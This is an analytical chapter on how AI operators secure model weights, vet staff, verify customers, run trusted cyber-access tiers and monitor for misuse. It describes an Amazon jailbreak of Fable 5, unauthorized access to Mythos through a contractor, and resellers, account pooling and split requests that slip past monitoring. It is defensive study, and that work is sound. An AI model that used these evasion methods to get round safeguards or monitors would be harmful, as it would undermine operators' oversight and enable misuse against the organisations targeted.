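An operator decides which of its staff and suppliers can reach the model's weights and the systems around them. It also decides which customers can use the model and which safeguards apply to them. The operator has to be much stricter with staff and suppliers, because it could permanently lose control of the weights through one wrong decision, whereas a bad customer can use the model only until the operator closes the account. Strict checks are also easier to apply to a few dozen colleagues than to millions of customers.

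### Staff who can reach the weights

The basic rule for internal access is least privilege, which gives each person only the permissions their current job requires. Someone who fixes the billing system doesn't need to open the model's weights. Most researchers don't either, because they can use the model through the copy-resistant interfaces described in the previous section. If a company builds those interfaces well, perhaps a few dozen people still need to handle the weights directly.

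Those few people could still do great damage, so Thiergart and colleagues, in their SL5 draft, call for two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that encrypt them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group. Software should enforce the rule, for example by giving each person part of a key, which is useless without the rest.

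As an invented example, suppose 30 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or of having lost control of their login. There is a 26% chance that the group includes at least one such person. If every copy needs two approvals, a thief needs two such people, and the chance that the group includes at least two is 3.6%. Cutting the group to ten people lowers that chance to 0.4%.

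Requiring two people to grant access helps less if both can be compromised together. A spy agency may recruit two friends, or one piece of malware may capture both logins. The NIST guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the pairs, so that two dishonest people can't count on working together. It also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency. An operator could let one person cut off access but always require two to grant it.

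### Five levels of vetting

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it comes to the protected models and critical systems. The company reviews each position every year. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below it.

| Level | Checks | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Background disclosure form, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
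| SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees | Two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Interviews, a new screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

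Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted the rooms that house the protected systems, and even then two of them must be present. Everyone else, including senior staff at SenL-4 and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company logs what they do.

The disclosure form copies the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. These include former employers but not classified intelligence files, so an applicant with a false history carefully prepared by a foreign agency might well pass. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough for SL5. If it isn't, they suggest that companies seek classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.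 Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to AI companies among the areas that need public and private coordination, but not among their ten most important priorities.

Government clearance would close part of the gap, but it doesn't guarantee loyalty. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames held a clearance throughout the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. An operator should assume vetting will sometimes fail, whoever does it. Thiergart and colleagues cite the weakness of private vetting as a reason to require two-person approval.

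Vetting also burdens honest staff. The NIST guidance notes that some insider crimes follow a visible pattern of resentment or conflict at work, so personnel records can help to direct monitoring, but it warns of serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Many AI researchers have family abroad, and a company that counted every foreign contact against them would lose people it needs. The draft calls for staff at SenL-3 and above to report such contacts, which is easier to accept, provided that the company doesn't quietly punish those who report.

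### Suppliers and contractors

A contractor with a working login is an insider, even if they are not an employee. Thiergart and colleagues would assign sensitivity levels to outside developers as they would to employees. Operators also have to limit what each contractor's login can open, as a case from April 2026 shows.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave only about 40 companies access so they could improve their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group used the contractor's access and guessed the model's online location, helped by information about Anthropic's habits that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training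 start-up. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. According to these accounts, the group used the model without permission but did not copy its weights.

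If the reports are right, the system did not check whether each person had permission to use that particular model when their request reached it. A hard-to-guess address does not replace this check, because addresses follow patterns and former colleagues remember them. A contractor's login should also give access only to what the contract covers and expire when the contract ends.

The number of people with access was also a problem. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Lindner also said that China must already have had the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this break-in.

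### Five steps at the outer gate

An operator's business depends on giving customers access, so it can't treat them all as strictly as the people entrusted with the model weights. It can choose among five levels of strictness and apply different levels to different models.

| Step | What it stops | Whom it shuts out | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up with an email address | Very little, though the operator can close an account | Almost nobody | Opening another account |
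| Payment and phone checks | Cheap creation of accounts in bulk | People without a bank card or an accepted phone number | Stolen cards, borrowed numbers, resold access |
| Identity documents | People who won't put their name to what they do; banned users who return under the same name | People without valid documents; people who need to stay anonymous | Stolen accounts, or accounts that a willing person has verified for someone else |
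| Checks on organisations | Invented companies | Hobbyists, informal groups, some new firms | Front companies, or dishonest staff at real ones |
| Approved-user programmes | People who can't show a legitimate need | Specialists without credentials; organisations in excluded places | An insider at an approved organisation, or a thief with its login |

Most operators can already tell which account sent a request, but an API key doesn't show who is using it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could oversee models in use, distinguishes identifying the account from the fuller "know your customer" checks that regulation can require.

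Identity documents narrow that gap. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical photo ID and may require a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, presumably because a thief could get those from a data leak, while a live selfie requires the document's owner to be present. The company applies the check only to certain uses. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has similar rules and lets each person verify only one account or organisation. That limit stops one person from verifying many accounts for others, but it also inconveniences an honest consultant who runs accounts for several clients.

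OpenAI may ask an organisation for its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, and for proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with public records.

Identity checks make bans more effective. A banned fraudster can replace a closed email account in a minute, but to pass an identity check again he needs another person's face and passport. The checks reveal little about a customer's intentions, so a fraudster with a valid passport and no record would pass on the first attempt.

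### Resold access and stolen accounts

Someone who can't pass the operator's customer checks can buy access from someone who has. A reseller opens accounts and forwards other people's requests through them for a fee. The operator sees a verified customer with a lot of traffic but doesn't know who is sending the requests.

*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. In 45.83% of the checks, the model that answered did not match the one advertised. This figure measures fraud against buyers, not how much misuse passes through resellers, but the audit does show that a market for these services exists.

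Operators need a different defence against stolen accounts, because the real customer wants to help. They can shorten the life of each access key. If a customer replaces its key once a year, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for six months on average. With weekly replacement, the average is three and a half days. Operators can also require a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. Neither measure stops a customer who lends or sells access on purpose, so operators have to rely on contracts that forbid resale and on detecting suspicious accounts.

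### Programmes for trusted cyber users

Security professionals need help that operators refuse to most people. For example, a hospital's security team may want a program that exploits a flaw in its own network to prove that the flaw is dangerous, but a criminal could send the same request. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax some safeguards for users they have vetted.

OpenAI launched its programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and added two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic replaced its single access level with three tiers in October. The table gives the terms as of around the start of December 2026.

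| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business check; second login factor; short-lived keys |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits | Proof of testing work; background checks; devices the organisation controls |
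| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as code review and checking patches | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced research on flaws | Separate approval and stronger verification |

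An applicant to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* proves its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it has the required protections. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, that the team has the necessary skills, and that someone with authority over each system approves every test beforehand.

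Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. An administrator must then assign the access to particular staff. On Anthropic's own API platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit for the two higher tiers loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Even approved users may not use the model for purposes such as extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

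An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation access. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's main business is defensive, whether a government could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic may therefore refuse an honest and competent applicant because of the country it works in.

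OpenAI keeps its special access off by default. An administrator has to enable it, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch it on before making a request. This keeps an approved employee's ordinary work under ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; relaxing those requires Red. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and its API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen login wouldn't work from any other address.

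OpenAI says individuals must register at least one physical security key and save recovery keys before they can start the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a deadline of 1 September 2026 for existing members, but OpenAI later set it at 1 October.

Both companies restrict sharing this access with others. OpenAI forbids reselling it or building it into a product for others. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use the model for clients, as long as the clients receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It also considers some defensive products, if customers can't direct the model or read its raw answers. These conditions keep a trained and vetted person, or at least a fixed program, between the model and people who haven't been vetted.

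Under the earlier test for "highest achievable", each company's programme shows what the other could do. Anthropic caps the number of users at its higher tiers, and OpenAI requires a hardware key from every individual. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived API keys there. An operator that offers comparable abilities would find it hard to argue that such measures aren't achievable.

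Some of the conditions are easier for Anthropic to enforce than others. It can check whether an approved workspace still has API keys and block the workspace if it does, but it relies on a testing firm's word that the firm ran proper background checks, because Anthropic's own systems don't show this.

The programmes resemble a plan in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better AI than attackers have. It recommends requiring an application, checks on the organisation and its staff, and logins with hardware keys. For the riskiest models, it suggests allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. That would stop most remote thieves and resellers, but few defenders could do their daily work that way.

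Access checks for AI models are less developed in biology than in cybersecurity. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how models handle dangerous biological questions, notes that neighbouring fields have checks based on a researcher's institution, but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI. The obstacles it lists include shared logins, faked identities, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. It proposes keeping the restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. That seems right, because a mistaken approval could do far more harm here than in most cyber work, and closing the account couldn't undo it.

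### The export-control order of June 2026

The public had no access to Anthropic's newest models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, because the company couldn't tell which of its users were American.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that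 a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* describes the measure as a requirement to obtain a licence, while Anthropic describes it as an order to suspend access. The practical effect was the same while the company had no licence.

The letter cited national security without details, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong incentive to present the jailbreak as minor.

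The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic had to restore it separately at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

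The episode shows that Anthropic could control access by model, since its other models stayed on, and by organisation, since it could readmit a list of approved ones, but not by nationality. An insurer may have 5,000 employees of 40 nationalities who all share one API key, so Anthropic can identify the insurer but not the individual employee. Even an identity check may not establish nationality, because a driving licence usually proves where someone lives rather than their citizenship, and some people have two passports.

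Anthropic could have asked each of its few vetted partners to limit Mythos 5 to the partner's US citizens, but the order didn't allow enough time. For a public model with hundreds of millions of users, there was no comparable list of users. The German broadcaster DW reported sharp criticism of the ban from the technology sector.

An operator could prepare for a similar order by finding out how quickly it can remove access by model, country, organisation and individual user, including at the cloud companies that run its models. It could also require customers to keep records of who uses its strongest models. Collecting every chatbot user's nationality would be hard to justify because anyone would need it so rarely. A government that wants a narrow restriction should base its order on something operators can check, such as a list of organisations, or give them time to build the missing control.

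### Privacy, anonymity and appeals

Identity checks create a new collection of sensitive data. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some users feared Anthropic's plans would lead the company to keep their documents and use them for other purposes. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer objected that face data could be sold if the company doing the checks went bankrupt, or stolen if that company was hacked.

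Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, such as to decide an appeal. These arrangements address the concern about training but do much less to prevent theft, because a company that checks identities for many services is an attractive target. Deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the result would reduce the damage from a theft, but would leave less evidence for appeals.

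Anonymity matters most to people with legitimate reasons to hide their identity, such as a journalist's source or a dissident whose government reads company records. Operators can best protect them by keeping ordinary use open and checking identity only for the model abilities that can do the most harm, such as writing exploits. A dissident who wants help with a leaflet doesn't need those abilities. Requiring a passport from everyone would expose such people and still not stop a fraudster who uses someone else's account.

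Applicants also complain of refusals without reasons. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, another forum post from 2025, a customer described passing the document check but still being denied access, with no explanation and no second attempt. OpenAI's current rules allow a retry in some cases, but staff can't override the result or give details about a specific decision. Secrecy is useful because a fraudster who learned which check he failed would know what to fix. But the checks can go wrong. OpenAI acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individuals affected and asked them to reapply. Operators that block people's professional work should have a trained reviewer examine disputed refusals, which could be done without telling applicants how the checks work.

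### Independent researchers and small firms

Individual researchers find many software flaws, yet neither company accepts individual applications for its stronger tiers. Someone who tests systems alone, with the owners' permission, can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but not the tools a large testing firm gets. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Criminals don't wait for approval, so excluding honest defenders reduces the advantage that the programmes should create.

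Anthropic accepts a small testing firm without a major credential if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These conditions exclude people who work alone and firms less than a year old. Anyone can still use Anthropic's generally available models to review code and fix known flaws. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company also offers $35 million in credits for the security of open-source software, though these pay for use and don't relax any safeguards.

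There is a fair case for treating individuals more strictly than organisations, which have colleagues who may notice misuse, a reputation to lose and an administrator who can remove a user. A person working alone has none of these checks, but an outside body could supply some of them. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent organisation could accredit individuals as qualified experts. Anthropic already accepts professional certificates as evidence from organisations and could do the same for people who work alone, perhaps with a named sponsor who answers for each test. Shared accreditation would also save researchers from submitting their passport to every operator, and it would leave less of the decision to companies that may withdraw access at their "sole discretion", as Anthropic's terms put it.

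## Monitoring for attempted misuse

Checks on customers reveal little about what they plan to do, so an operator also has to watch how they use the model. Very few conversations are harmful, and the rest contain innocent people's private business. A monitoring system therefore has to find the harmful ones without making staff read many of the others.

### From the log to a decision

An operator can log the text of each request and answer, along with metadata such as the account, time, IP address, payment method and text length. Metadata reveals less about the customer than the text does, and it often connects one account to another. Logging doesn't identify misuse by itself, but investigators can't review activity that the operator didn't record.

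Live classifiers check requests and answers. Anthropic checks its model's answers either before delivery, when it can still block them, or afterwards, when the check can take longer and use a larger model. If a swindler who targets pensioners asks for a fake bank letter demanding a password, the classifier may well flag the request. If he asks for a polite reminder about an overdue form, the classifier has little evidence of fraud, because real banks send such letters every day. Some users also get past the classifier with a jailbreak.

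Hours or days later, the operator can look at many conversations together. Anthropic has two methods for this. Clio groups conversations by subject and gives staff a summary of each group. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can judge a long series without reading all of it. With these methods, staff might notice several hundred bank reminders from an account that doesn't belong to a bank.

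An operator that wants to know what its misuse classifier misses should take most of its sample from conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold. Random samples are much less useful when misuse is rare. If one conversation in a million is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one.

The swindler may also spread his letters over 50 accounts, each of which looks like a small business. The operator connects these accounts by comparing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one group of accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that registers accounts automatically and tools that pool them, which can hide each user's traffic from safety monitoring. Google suggests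 looking for network data associated with these pooling services.

Conversely, one account can hide many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an apparently ordinary account that was actually a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An operator that assumed the account belonged to a single person would have misunderstood almost all of its activity.

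Human investigators can add evidence from outside the service. Anthropic's investigators get leads from their own detection tools, colleagues who enforce the rules, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives an example of how such evidence helps. Someone used Google's model Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same person target all those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The later attack made the purpose clear, since a salesperson might also look up email addresses.

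The operator must then decide whether to warn the customer, restrict the account or ban it. A warning suits a customer who may have made a mistake, or a business whose end user caused the problem. A restriction can be a lower rate limit or a demand for identification. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. Clear or serious cases call for an immediate ban.

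Deciding when to ban an account can be difficult. A ban stops that account's activity but alerts the people behind it, who may have hundreds more. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to the organisation behind them rather than banning them individually. Delaying bans in this way is sensible in a distillation campaign, where another day gives the copier somewhat more data, but it would be a mistake during a break-in. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

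### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even with these low error rates, it produces 95 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones each day, because there are a million times as many harmless conversations as malicious ones.

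The operator can run a second check on only the flagged conversations. If that check keeps 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 malicious and 1,000 harmless conversations remain. Roughly 8% of the remaining conversations are malicious, about 80 times the share before the second check. The two checks together miss 14 or 15 malicious conversations a day.

The table shows how many staff would be needed to review every remaining alert, assuming that each alert takes 15 minutes, that a reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts and works five days a week, and that the service runs every day. The last row covers a second check that makes many of the same mistakes as the first.

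| Stage (illustrative figures per day) | Malicious | Harmless | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5,800 |
| After an independent second check | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 63 |
| After a second check that repeats many of the first one's mistakes | 86 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 1,750 |

A large operator can employ 63 reviewers, though it would need more to cover holidays, nights and other languages. It is much less likely to employ 5,800, so most alerts would go unread without a good second check.

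Reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirm 90% of the malicious conversations but also wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones, they will report about 77 real offenders and 20 innocent customers a day. About a fifth of the resulting bans would be unjust. An operator that bans customers based on these reviews therefore also needs a working appeals process.

The figures in the middle row hold only if the second check is independent of the first. But a computer security teacher who asks how a piece of malware works may set off both checks, because both react to the same words. In the last row, the second check flags 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, and the operator needs almost 28 times as many reviewers. The operator can discover this overlap only by testing the second check on harmless conversations that the first has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

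The best way to make the second check more independent is to base it on different information. If the first check analyzes the text, the second could use the account's age, payment history and network address, and whether the customer has a verified reason to ask. The teacher may then pass, because her account belongs to a university and has been used normally for two years.

The operator can also judge accounts rather than single conversations. If the 100 million conversations come from ten million accounts with ten each, and false alarms occur at random, only about one harmless account a day will set off the first check three times. An account with ten malicious conversations will almost certainly set it off that often. Real false alarms aren't random, though, because the teacher may set off the check every day of term. And someone who needs only one harmful answer, or spreads requests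 over many accounts, never reaches three alerts. Serious dangers such as biological weapons therefore still need an alarm for single requests, even though it produces more false alarms.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common the misuse is. If 100,000 of the 100 million conversations were fraudulent, the same first check would flag 95,000 real cases along with its 100,000 false ones, and almost half the alerts would be correct. If an operator quotes a single accuracy figure for its monitoring, that figure may mostly reflect how well it detects common misuse such as spam. A regulator should ask for the share of correct alerts for each kind of harm.

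### What operators have found

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure covers violations of several sets of rules, including the list of countries where the company offers its service, so it is a poor measure of serious misuse. Operators' threat reports cover far fewer cases in more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025.

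The best-known case is an espionage campaign from September 2025, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic suspects of working for a state used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its monitoring, but too late to prevent those break-ins. It banned the accounts and added defences to flag such attacks.

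The espionage group's requests were less unusual than its attack. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The espionage group scored 100. It used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of accounts with medium scores used a comparable number. The group stood out because the AI carried out many steps in sequence with little human direction, while people chose the strategy and controlled the final removal of data.

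Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques and the user's apparent skill were both weak guides to risk. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, and skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest warning sign was a request for help moving from one machine to another inside a network. Such requests came from only 54 accounts, whose risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A monitoring system that only counts suspicious requests would therefore give too little priority to some of the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for long sequences of autonomous steps.

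The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is some evidence that attackers were getting more help from AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse rather than a random sample of attackers, and the assessment wasn't fully independent because Claude graded the users' technical skill.

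By September 2026, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, using the method of the 2025 campaign. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they had. Microsoft had reported on one of the group's theft methods in July. Security companies can see an attack's effects by studying victims' machines, and the model's operator can see how the attack was prepared, so each can supply evidence the other lacks.

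In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini for programming, translation and research on targets, but saw no "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. One North Korean group used the model to look up technical job roles and salaries at defence companies, apparently so it could pose as a recruiter. In September, Google reported more autonomous attacks and the theft of access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

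OpenAI's reports contain more about propaganda and fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams as well as covert political campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that posted on social media about subjects such as electricity prices and US tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russians set up a fake research centre for Latin America, and the local people they hired seem not to have known whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

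Some fraud is almost impossible to recognise from the conversation alone. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised human matches. Over two weeks, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, so no single exchange revealed the deception. A classifier that blocked all such role play would also have shut down many honest services.

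The reports contain little about how quickly operators detect misuse. Google recognised one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in real time. By contrast, a criminal used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI's June report doesn't give the number of accounts the company banned or how long they were active. Operators could make these reports much more useful by publishing the typical time from the first harmful request to detection, and from detection to a ban, for each kind of misuse.

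### Distillation through false accounts

Companies that copy a model through distillation send so many requests that monitoring should have a good chance of detecting them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 false accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported further campaigns and named seven companies in all. The table gives its figures, but the rows cover different periods and aren't directly comparable.

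| Company named by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 total |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 total |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
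| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the bans after February didn't end the practice. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

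Even campaigns this large can look ordinary when each account is viewed separately. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 each on average. An insurer's letter-summarising software could easily send as many. The requests also look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign becomes visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, aimed at the same narrow ability.

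Distillers make detection harder by mixing their requests with other people's. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Hosts can still detect distillation early. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

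Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on AI chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations.

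According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' answers. Google has also found distillation attempts against its models, though it says they came from private companies and researchers around the world. The evidence that large-scale distillation happens is therefore stronger than the public evidence for any one company's share of it.

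Monitoring can't catch every form of distillation. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts from data sellers, who got them from services that genuine users relied on to reach Claude. Those users may have behaved like any other customers, so the operator would have to notice the service that saved and sold their conversations.

### Misuse that nobody detects

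Every figure in these reports counts only the misuse that an operator found. If bans double, there may be twice as many offenders, or the operator may have become better at finding them. A company that reports no cases may have excellent safeguards or no working monitoring.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described an example of what the reports miss, an attack program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded from the code's style that criminals had developed it with AI, though it didn't believe they had used Gemini. Google found the program but not the conversations that produced it. The criminals may have used another operator's service, which may not have detected them, or a downloaded model that nobody monitored.

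People who misuse AI also divide their work among services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. The dating company used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies, and a third model for pictures. Each model's operator could see only its own part of the scheme. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies. Sharing is probably the only way any of them could understand such a scheme.

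An operator can estimate part of the misuse it misses by planting test cases. Suppose its testers carry out 100 simulated frauds without telling the monitoring team, and the team catches 60. If the team also found 300 real frauds that month, the true total would be roughly 500, assuming that real fraudsters behave like the testers. Careful ones probably don't, so the total is likely to be higher. Even so, a regulator can judge the quality of the monitoring better from this test than from the number of banned accounts.

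### Logs and privacy

A longer log lets an operator detect slower patterns of misuse. If an offender sends one revealing request every ten days, a 30-day log will contain three of them, enough for an investigator to connect, while a seven-day log will never contain more than one. But with the longer log, the operator also has to protect about four times as many innocent conversations. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models is a compromise between detecting slow patterns and limiting the number of stored conversations.

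Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the operator doesn't keep their prompts or answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want this. Live classifiers can still check each request, but staff have no text to sample, summarise or investigate afterwards.

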